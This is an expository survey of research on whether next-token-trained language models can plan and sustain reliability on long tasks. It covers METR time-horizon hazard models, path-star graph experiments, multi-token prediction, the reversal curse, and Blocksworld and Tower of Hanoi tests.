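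The model predicts that the horizon for 80 percent success is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. METR had measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own formula, though he had not run a formal test. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant risk would reduce their success rate to 6 percent at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

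In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk of failure per minute (the hazard rate) is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has gotten through the early part of a task.

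The change matters most far from the 50 percent horizon. With a constant risk, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours succeeds on 6 percent of 40-hour tasks and is 99 percent reliable on tasks of about nine minutes. With k = 0.6, it succeeds on 20 percent of the 40-hour tasks but is 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's formula fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord rightly warns that these high-reliability horizons are deeply uncertain, because nearly all the evidence comes from success rates much closer to 50 percent.

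### Why the curve cannot settle it

If the risk of failure declines over time across a whole set of tasks, it does not necessarily decline within any one of them. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 73 percent of one-hour tasks. If the risk stayed constant at that rate, it would succeed on 0.6 percent of 16-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 25 percent, because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind of task. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

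Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. A success curve of the kind METR fits can arise from tasks in which the risk rises, however precisely researchers measure the curve. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Let Z stand for how difficult a particular task is for the agent, and suppose the chance of success in one run is e^(−Z·(t/s)^k), where s is a constant and e is now the base of natural logarithms. If the runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability

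e^(−2Z·(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding in a single run on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If k is 1, succeeding on two one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding on one two-hour task. If risk falls during a task (k below 1), the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if risk rises (k above 1), it is shorter.

Zhao found no model with a clearly falling risk in METR's published runs. For the strongest models in the newer of two data releases, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.52, which makes two one-hour successes equivalent to one success at about 1.4 hours. That would mean a rising risk, but the evidence is fragile. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the results ruled out a constant or falling risk for all five of the strongest models in the older release and three of five in the newer one. Using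 only tasks whose human times METR had measured directly, Zhao could not rule out a constant or falling risk for any of the ten strongest models in the newer release. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which METR's data cannot confirm.

Even a reliable finding that k is above 1 would have two possible explanations. Errors might compound within a task, as in the running-sum experiment, or longer tasks might be harder for AI in ways that the time humans take does not capture. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to separate the two explanations.

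Failures are far from random across repeated runs. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60 percent expected if the results were independent. Much of an agent's failure on long tasks therefore comes from tasks it consistently cannot do, whereas LeCun's formula describes a capable agent that eventually makes a mistake.

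### What remains of the argument

The formula is right about work in which a single uncorrected error is fatal. The error rate in such work has to fall in proportion to the increase in length. If permanent errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla law, ten times the length would take about 400,000 times the training compute. In a related argument, *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) contends that scaling laws severely limit how far language models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions, and that raising their reliability to scientific standards is therefore intractable.

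Released models have improved much faster than that calculation implies. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, METR's measured horizon grew about 90-fold. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it rose about 70-fold over the same period, which would have only halved errors under the loss exponent. Better training methods, written reasoning and tools that let agents check their work could all have contributed to the difference. Slow improvement from pretraining alone therefore doesn't limit how fast the whole system improves, although METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, which makes mistakes on them among the easiest to catch.

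The formula also applies to any process that builds on its own earlier steps, whatever its training objective. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) recommends an alternative that would plan by feeding a model's predictions about the world back into it, so errors could accumulate there too. He proposes limiting them by making long-range predictions less detailed. His main complaint about language-model agents in that lecture, however, was that they go straight from a situation to an action, with no way to imagine the action's effects. A low error rate on a running sum doesn't answer that complaint, because Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan.

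## Small controlled experiments: planning tasks that next-token training fails to learn

The error-accumulation argument rests on the assumption that training has produced a good next-token predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their path-finding puzzle to test this assumption. The puzzle is easy to solve, and the test puzzles come from the same random generator as the training puzzles, so a model's failure can't be blamed on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Because the data are artificial, researchers can also change one feature at a time, but the data look nothing like ordinary text.

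### A path-star graph

A path-star graph consists of several separate paths that leave one centre node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths from node 4:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the nine edges only as a list in random order, for example "10 6, 4 8, 1 3, 2 7, 9 1, 4 5, 8 2, 4 9, 5 10", followed by the start node 4 and a goal, here 7. It must then write the path 4 8 2 7. The node numbers and the order of the edges change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model needs a general method.

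The easy method is to work backwards from 7. The only edge into 7 comes from 2, and the only edge into 2 comes from 8, which is next to the centre, 4. The path is therefore 4, 8, 2, 7. A solver working forwards would have to follow all three paths to see which one reaches 7. Either way, the solver needs to know the rest of the path before writing 8, which makes this a lookahead task.

### How teacher forcing gives the answer away

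Because teacher forcing shows the model the true path so far, its three predictions after node 4 differ greatly in difficulty.

| Path so far | Next node | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 |
| 4 8 | 2 | Find the edge that starts with 8 |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | Find the edge that starts with 2 |

Only the first prediction requires lookahead. For the others, the model can look up a single edge and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. An attention mechanism much like an induction head can carry it out. Since the shortcut gives the right answer in every training example, adding examples doesn't make the model less likely to use it.

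Once a model has learned the shortcut, its loss on the later nodes is close to zero, so they hardly affect its parameters. If the model had to work out 2 from the goal without being shown 8, it would learn part of the method for finding 8. With the shortcut, it can learn that method only from predicting 8 itself, which it gets right only if it traces the whole path correctly.

On a graph with two paths of 19 nodes, a model that guesses the first node and then follows edges perfectly has an average loss of only 0.036 per token (ln 2 divided by 19), but it writes the wrong path half the time.

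### The argument from exponential search

To explain why one token might not be enough, Bachmann and Nagarajan treat learning as a search for the right sequence of operations. Finding the node that precedes a given node is one such operation. Let C be the set of candidate operations and |C| the number of them. Their proposition has three conditions:

- The task requires a combination of l operations from C, each with a discrete output.
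- Changing even one of these operations completely changes each of the first k tokens of the answer.
- Training provides information only about those k tokens.

The time needed to learn the task then grows at least in proportion to |C|^l, where |C| is the number of candidates for each operation and l is the number of operations. With ten candidates, there are 10,000 possible combinations of four operations and 10^19 of 19. A learner with three of four operations right does no better than one with none right, so the loss doesn't fall as the learner gets closer.

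Bachmann and Nagarajan list several exceptions. A pretrained model may already have seen similar problems solved step by step, the paths may be short, or the graphs may be small enough to memorise. A model might also be predisposed to use the same operation at every step, which leaves only |C| possibilities to try. This exception weakens the proposition for the path-star task itself, because the solution repeats one operation. Bachmann and Nagarajan also acknowledge that a transformer might learn a parallel method instead of following the path one step at a time, and that they have no formal proof of their overall argument. The proposition makes the failure plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens.

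### Accuracy at the level of guessing

For each graph shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples with node numbers drawn from a pool of 100. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is a recurrent network that does not use attention. The table gives the percentage of new graphs on which GPT-2 Large wrote the whole path correctly. Path lengths exclude the centre.

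| Graph | Guessing | Standard training | Path written backwards | No true path in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 4 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 19 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 paths of 4 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 paths of 4 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 paths of 4 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With d paths, standard training gave an accuracy of about 1/d, as if the model picked a path at random. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, did no better, scoring 48.5 percent with two short paths and 20.2 percent with five, so attention is not the cause. A shortage of examples also seems an unlikely cause for the smallest graph, because its eight edges can appear in 40,320 orders and 200,000 examples cover nearly all of them. In principle, a model could have memorised where the answer is in each order.

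Two further tests support the shortcut explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first node, the models followed that path to its end at least 95 percent of the time, except on graphs with 20 paths, where they struggled even to fit the training data. Given the correct first node, a model completed the path almost perfectly, even at a length of 40. The model therefore fails at its first decision, before errors can accumulate.

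Reversing the answer removes the difficulty. If the model has to write 7 2 8 4, each node is the only one that precedes the node just written, so the model can solve the task by looking up one edge at a time. The networks can learn these backward steps, but they fail when they have to carry out all of them internally before writing anything.

The last column of the table comes from "teacherless" training, in which a repeated dummy token replaces the true path in the input. The shortcut no longer works, so the model must predict every node from the graph and the goal. GPT-2 Large solved three of the five graph shapes this way, and in the run the researchers followed most closely, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first. The small transformer solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none. Without the shortcut, the task was often too hard for a model to fit even the training examples.

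### Settings in which teacher forcing works

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with two million graphs and 11 training runs for each setting, and every standard run failed. The runs also failed when the model had to predict only the first node. The shortcut can't directly interfere with learning in that version, because there are no later nodes for it to predict. The remaining question is why a model can't learn to find the first node when the goal is its only clue.

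The failure depends partly on how the puzzle presents the graph. When Frydenlund kept each path's edges together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph, every run succeeded on graphs with up to five paths. This is weak evidence of lookahead, though, because a model can find the first node by counting a fixed number of positions back from the goal. A better test used fully shuffled edges and a transformer whose first half can read the edge list in both directions. Trained with teacher forcing and two different goals for each graph, this model learned the three-path task in 3 of 11 runs.

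The standard design, in which each token can use only earlier ones, remained unsolved until Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained small transformers on a constant supply of new graphs. The original task still defeated them, even with only nine nodes. Several small changes to the training data made it learnable:

- **Varying the goal.** The goal can be any node on a path. In the example, a model asked for the path to 8 only has to copy the goal, while 2 requires one backward step and 7 requires two.
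- **Varying the length.** Paths of different lengths likewise give the model easier versions of the same problem.
- **Hiding part of the answer.** If the input hides node 8, the model has to find 2 by working back from 7.
- **Adding branches.** The model trains on certain branching trees, and the test uses ordinary path-star graphs.

Frydenlund argues that all these changes let a model learn the backward method one step at a time. Varying the goal or the length leaves the shortcut fully available, and the model still trains on the next token with teacher forcing. Learning the backward method under these conditions refutes the strong claim that such training cannot produce lookahead. The shortcut alone also does not explain the failure, because a model can learn both the shortcut and the backward method if the data include easier versions of the task.

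The successes are fragile. None of the methods kept working as the number or length of the paths increased, although the experiments went no further than five paths of 15 nodes. Varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a fixed training set, 100 node numbers and the query after the graph.

Frydenlund also questions whether the task measures planning. In one experiment, models first had to list the two ends of every path, which involves no choice between paths. They could identify the nodes next to the centre and the nodes at the far ends but couldn't pair them correctly, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is in reconstructing paths from scattered edges. Since the puzzle was meant to require internal work before the first token, whether that work counts as planning is partly a matter of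 definition. But the distinction affects how far the result extends, because a novelist or a programmer rarely has to reassemble a problem from a shuffled list of arbitrary numbers.

### When the graph is in the parameters

In all these experiments, the model reads a new graph in every prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) instead had models memorise one large path-star graph during training. The training examples included every edge, in both directions, and the complete paths to some of the end nodes. They then tested the models on paths to the remaining end nodes, which the models had never seen in full.

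Next-token training now worked. In one experiment, the team trained models on the edges and on only the first nodes of 75 percent of the paths. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, both a transformer and Mamba then found the first node of unseen paths with up to 100 percent accuracy. A graph of 50,000 nodes with paths of at most ten steps has about 5,000 paths or more, so guessing would almost never succeed.

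According to the proposition on exponential search, learning the first node in isolation should have been extremely hard. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the success to how the models store the graph. Training moves the vectors that represent nodes on the same path closer together. The model can then find the first node by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most like the goal's, without tracing the path. The vectors form this pattern even when the model trains only on single edges. When the team froze the vectors at random values, so that the model had to store the edges as a lookup table, the model failed to learn the multi-step task.

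The proposition's conditions do not hold here, because the model replaces a sequence of steps with one comparison, much as a person who knows a city well can point towards the station without recalling every street. This method requires long exposure to one fixed graph, so it helps explain how a model could connect facts that appear many times in its training data, but it doesn't help with a new puzzle in the prompt. On large graphs, the researchers also had to add the reversed edges to the training data, which therefore contained every backward step separately, though never a whole sequence of them.

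### Predicting two tokens instead of one

Instead of changing the data, researchers can change what the model has to predict. In multi-token prediction, a network has k output layers that predict the next k tokens from the same text. The loss at position t is the average of their losses:

loss = −(1/k) · [log P1(x(t+1) | x1, …, xt) + … + log Pk(x(t+k) | x1, …, xt)]

With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used the additional outputs only in training, and their models generated one token at a time in testing. On graphs with two five-node paths, a 16-million-parameter transformer trained to predict two tokens reached 100 percent accuracy with half a million examples. The same architecture trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent however many examples it had.

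Predicting two tokens partly blocks the shortcut, because the model has to make the second prediction without seeing the node before it. To test whether multi-token training helps only by blocking the shortcut, Huang and colleagues used binary trees as a control. Every node on the way to the goal splits in two, so the previous node never determines the next one. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, which supports the view that the shortcut had been an obstacle. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with small models or little data, so it must also help in some other way. The control doesn't completely isolate the shortcut's effect, because the later forks in a tree are easier versions of the first one, which a model needs, according to Frydenlund.

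Huang and colleagues looked for the additional benefit in a simplified transformer with two layers. One of their examples has the edges 3 7, 6 0, 7 2 and 3 6, followed by the goal 0 and the start 3. The correct path is 3 6 0. The model learns to solve it backwards in two stages:

1. From the last token in the prompt, the second output must predict 0, the goal, which is always one position back. This trains the first layer to look one position back everywhere. Within the edge 6 0, the first layer therefore connects 0 to 6.
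2. The second layer learns to find the goal, 0, in the edge list and to read what the first layer has retrieved there. The result is 6, the node the model has to write next.

Next-token training alone gives the first layer a misleading signal. The untrained second layer weights every position equally, so training pushes the first layer to attend to positions that might contain the answer. The position just before the last token always contains the goal and never the answer, so training moves attention away from the position that the backward method needs. The same network could represent the solution, so the failure comes from how training proceeds.

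The proof assumes for convenience that the second output is connected directly to the first layer, that the two layers learn one after the other, and that the goal is always next to the start. The graph also has only one node between the centre and the goal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary next-token training to succeed on a graph that small. The simplified network may therefore fail for a reason that doesn't apply to a standard transformer. Huang and colleagues did find similar backward attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained with multi-token prediction on larger graphs, so their explanation of why multi-token prediction succeeds is more credible than their explanation of why next-token training fails.

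### Countdown and satisfiability

Two less artificial tasks also require work ahead of the first token. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by calculating 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. 3-SAT is a version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves three variables. One bad early choice can make either problem impossible to finish. Huang and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

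| Tokens predicted at once in training | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 6 | 63.2 | 82.0 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large, but on Countdown, predicting a second token made practically no difference, and predicting seven added less than five points. We therefore can't infer much from the dramatic path-star result about how much the same change will help on another task.

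The size of the benefit also varies between studies of the same task. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500,000 Countdown problems and tested them on targets absent from training. Next-token training reached 33.1 percent accuracy. Predicting one additional token raised this to 39.2 percent, and predicting eight raised it to 57.3 percent. Most of the arithmetic errors were in the last equation, where a model that had started poorly often wrote a false equation to reach the target.

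### Predicting order, and predicting the model's own state

Predicting the exact token several places ahead can be harder than a model needs for planning. Among the methods Frydenlund tested is a form of token-order prediction, which asks only for a ranking. At node 4 in the original example, the model should score 8 above 2, 2 above 7, and all three above the nodes on other paths. For each pair, the loss is

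loss = max(0, 1 − (score of the earlier node − score of the later node))

The ranking loss is zero once the earlier node's score is at least one point higher than the later node's. At the first prediction, the model has to identify every node on the correct path, so it can't rely on looking up one edge. Ranking made the path-star task learnable and worked better than training the model to predict the remaining nodes without regard to order. But like the changes to the data, it stopped working on larger graphs.

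Teoh and colleagues have the model predict its own internal state. At each token, a transformer's final layer produces a vector, from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. During training, a small additional network takes this vector and the actual next token, and predicts the vector that the transformer will produce one position later. The training loss has three parts:

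loss = next-token loss + a · (error in the predicted vector) + b · (difference between the token probabilities from the predicted and actual vectors)

The constants a and b set the weights of the additions. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model meets the next-token and next-vector goals perfectly, each vector contains everything from the preceding text that is useful for predicting the rest. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can always look back at earlier tokens instead of summarising them.

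With Bachmann and Nagarajan's 200,000 examples and 100 node numbers, this method solved nearly all path-star graphs of three shapes, including one with seven paths of six nodes. None of the rival methods that predict additional tokens succeeded on all three. Huang's team got a perfect score with two-token prediction, but used more examples and tested a small graph. On Countdown, predicting the next vector scored 54.8 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for predicting one additional token. With eight steps of prediction, the lead shrank to 1.4 points (58.7 against 57.3 percent).

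Teoh and colleagues also trained models on random routes through Manhattan. With next-token training, a model's preferred next turn was always legal, and 97.0 percent of its complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. When the researchers forced it to take random legal detours, only 85 percent of its routes were valid. Predicting the next vector raised these figures to 98.7 and 95 percent, and multi-token prediction did equally well on the detours. A model can therefore choose a legal turn every time and still have a flawed map, though the flaw here was only partial, unlike the complete failure on path-star graphs.

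### From small puzzles to language models

The path-star result shows that a model can reach low next-token loss without learning to look ahead, but it doesn't show that large language models have the same defect. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on graphs of a single shape, always with the goal at the end of a path. Ordinary text is far more varied, with problems of many lengths, partial solutions, and answers that begin with their conclusions. Frydenlund found that this kind of variety could make lookahead learnable, though the models learned only small cases. Nobody has shown that web text contains the easier versions a model would need to learn a given hard problem.

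Written reasoning changes the task more fundamentally, because a model that can write "7 comes from 2, and 2 comes from 8" before its answer needs no internal lookahead. The experiments with reversed paths show that next-token training can teach those steps very well. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this, but they object that the reasoning has to come before the first token of the answer, and that it is unclear what such reasoning would look like for a task like writing a story.

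A model also has to learn which intermediate steps to write. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, models could list the nodes of the correct path in any order before answering. Listing them backwards would have made the task trivial, but the models did not learn to do this, and most runs on larger graphs failed. As in Malach's theorem, the training text has to demonstrate the useful steps, unless another form of training rewards the model for finding them.

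Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects fiction, but they have not tested this. In a story with a conflict, a revelation about the past and a resolution, the writer has to know the revelation before writing the conflict. A model trained on finished stories can learn to predict the resolution from the revelation, and may never learn to plan the revelation in advance. Teoh and colleagues found that, in models trained on simple children's stories, adding next-vector prediction made the internal states more informative about words up to 20 tokens ahead. This shows that next-token training leaves some useful information out of those states, but it doesn't show that the resulting models plan stories badly.

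The benefit almost disappeared when Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 58.82 percent with next-token prediction and 59.21 percent with the best version of next-vector prediction. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that require little planning, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit on harder tasks. But it shows that a training objective can greatly improve performance on a path-star graph while hardly changing the scores developers usually use to compare models.

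The small experiments apply most directly to a large model that must answer an unfamiliar problem without writing any steps. If its training text never included easier versions of the problem, the model faces much the same task as the models that had to find node 8 from the goal alone.

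## Large models tested and probed for planning

Researchers can retrain a small model with one feature changed, but they can rarely do this with a large commercial one. Instead they test the finished model, or examine the activations of a model with public parameters, which are the numbers the network computes while making a prediction. When a model fails a test, the cause may be the next-token objective, the architecture, the training data or the test itself, and finding out which usually takes a second experiment.

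### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. A model that learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, though a person could. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as the name of the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", with 30 phrasings of each, then gave it the descriptions and asked for the names. When the training sentences had put the description first, the model was right 96.7 percent of the time. When they had put the name first, accuracy was zero, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

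GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33 percent of the same pairs. Llama models had the same weakness, although they weren't trained to withhold information about private individuals, as GPT-4 may have been.

This failure comes from what training stores rather than from faulty logic at the time of use, because models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Learning to predict a name after a description trains the model to get from the description to the name, but not the other way around. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, scored about 80 percent on a reversal test on which Llama scored zero. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's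 score by about 70 points.

Changing the data also helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. Their models still predicted one token after another, so the curse comes from combining a one-directional objective with text that gives a fact in only one order. More web text doesn't remove it, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. Noroozizadeh's team likewise found that models memorising large graphs needed the reversed edges in their training data.

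### Common tasks and likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict where models would fail. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text, and on questions whose answers are likely pieces of text, even when neither makes the task easier. Their best example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than the rest. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with those three shifts and less than 3 percent with any other.

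| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rarer version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | 9/5 · x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 · x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending | 80% | Ascending | 82% |

The first formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a control because web text mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse.

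These gaps are mainly evidence about the training data. Any learner does better at what it has practised. Most people, for example, recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards. The effect of the answer's probability is more closely connected to the training objective. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ciphers when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. In one case, it decoded a sentence about a plan as a warning about the apocalypse.

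Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(answer) · P(code | answer)

Suppose a model that has only partly learned a cipher rates the right answer as fitting the code ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong answer is a thousand times as common in English. The model will then treat the wrong answer as a hundred times as probable. A model that had fully learned the cipher would give every wrong answer zero probability of matching the code, so how common each answer is in English would no longer matter. Models therefore fall back on how likely the text is when they are unsure of the procedure.

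A later test fits this account. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared, and o1-preview formed 99.9 percent of the second-letter acronyms correctly. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

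Part of the apparent progress also came from tests that had become too easy. On a harder sorting task, where every word began with "i", o1-preview again did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It wrote far more reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though it got almost all of both kinds right.

Probability still influences a model's answer when the model writes out its steps, because it generates those steps from the same kind of distribution. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) studies this with shift ciphers, because a shift of 13 takes more counting than a shift of 2 but is much more common. McCoy's team suggests handing such tasks to ordinary code, which agents can now do routinely. The remaining influence matters most when a model can't run code and the right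 answer looks improbable.

### Plans for moving blocks

Cipher tasks require following a procedure but not choosing between plans. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a gripper moves one block at a time to build a required arrangement. If block A is on block B and B has to end up on A, the plan is to lift A, put it on the table, lift B and stack it on A. Each action has preconditions, such as an empty gripper, and effects that later actions depend on.

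Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues built a benchmark called PlanBench from problems like these. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4's plans worked about 12 percent of the time on average across several domains. GPT-4 did much worse on a disguised version of Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and objects with misleading words but leaves the logic unchanged. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches through possible action sequences, so the drop shows that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. When the same group tested o1-preview in 2024, it solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, but did much worse on problems that needed longer plans.

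Models improved again in 2025. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on tasks from a recent planning competition, written in a formal planning language. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established classical planner. All three models solved fewer tasks when the names in them were disguised, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

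GPT-5 overcame the planning failures of 2023 while still writing its plans one token at a time, so those failures did not reveal a general limit on generating text that way. It is harder to say whether they revealed a limit of the pretraining objective, because the models that overcame them were also trained with reinforcement learning and could reason at length before answering. Models still do worse on disguised problems, and the training data seems to be the cause, because disguising a problem changes only how familiar its words are.

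### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, compared models with and without written reasoning on four puzzles whose size can be increased step by step: Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and Blocksworld. A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped at intermediate sizes. Beyond some size, which differed between puzzles, both kinds of model failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their token limit.

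Tower of Hanoi shows how hard such a collapse is to interpret. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. The table assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, and needs about ten tokens to write it.

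| Discs | Moves | Chance of no error | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | 327,670 |

Under these assumptions, success collapses between eight and twelve discs even though the model's ability to choose a move does not change. The method for solving the puzzle stays the same, so a larger tower mainly tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure without error. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the algorithm did not delay the collapse. They took this as a sign of weak reasoning, but it also suggests that finding a plan was not the main difficulty.

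In a reply to the paper, Lawsen (2025) objected that solving the largest towers takes more text than the models could write. By token count, this is true for 15 discs but not for ten, where the list of moves would fit several times over into the 64,000 tokens available to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lawsen also avoided the length problem by asking models for a program that prints the solution, and they did well. But many textbooks contain such programs, so writing one may take only recall.

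His other objection invalidates part of the data. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test counted the models' answers as failures. The objection doesn't apply to failures with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two disputed tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still had trouble at around eight discs when asked for the Hanoi moves in stages, so output length did not fully explain the failures. On river crossings that have a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because they need a boat that holds at least four, which allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair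 returns, and the cycle repeats.

The flaws in the test account for the failures on impossible crossings and on the tallest towers. The errors at eight discs and the failures at three pairs are real, but the experiment doesn't show that next-token prediction caused them, because all the reasoning models had further training and the study did not compare different objectives.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

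Behavioural tests cannot show whether a model planned anything before it began to write. Researchers at Anthropic looked for such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ways to complete the couplet. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

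The Anthropic team, led by Lindsey, broke Claude's activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. That line normally ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, it ended with "a powerful habit".

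The second result makes this evidence of planning. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, so the feature influenced the line and was not just a side effect of processing "carrot". This refutes the claim that a model writing one token at a time can never prepare for a later one. But the plan covered only a single line. Claude's training had also gone beyond next-token prediction, so the experiment can't show at which stage it learned to plan.

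Nainani and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions:

- Translated into vocabulary, the feature ranks that later token among its top candidates.
- Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and removes the later token from the output.

They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Given a nearly identical prompt, the version trained to follow instructions wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. The features that favoured "habit" affected the output only just before the final word. The model had improvised a valid rhyme, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence of a plan.

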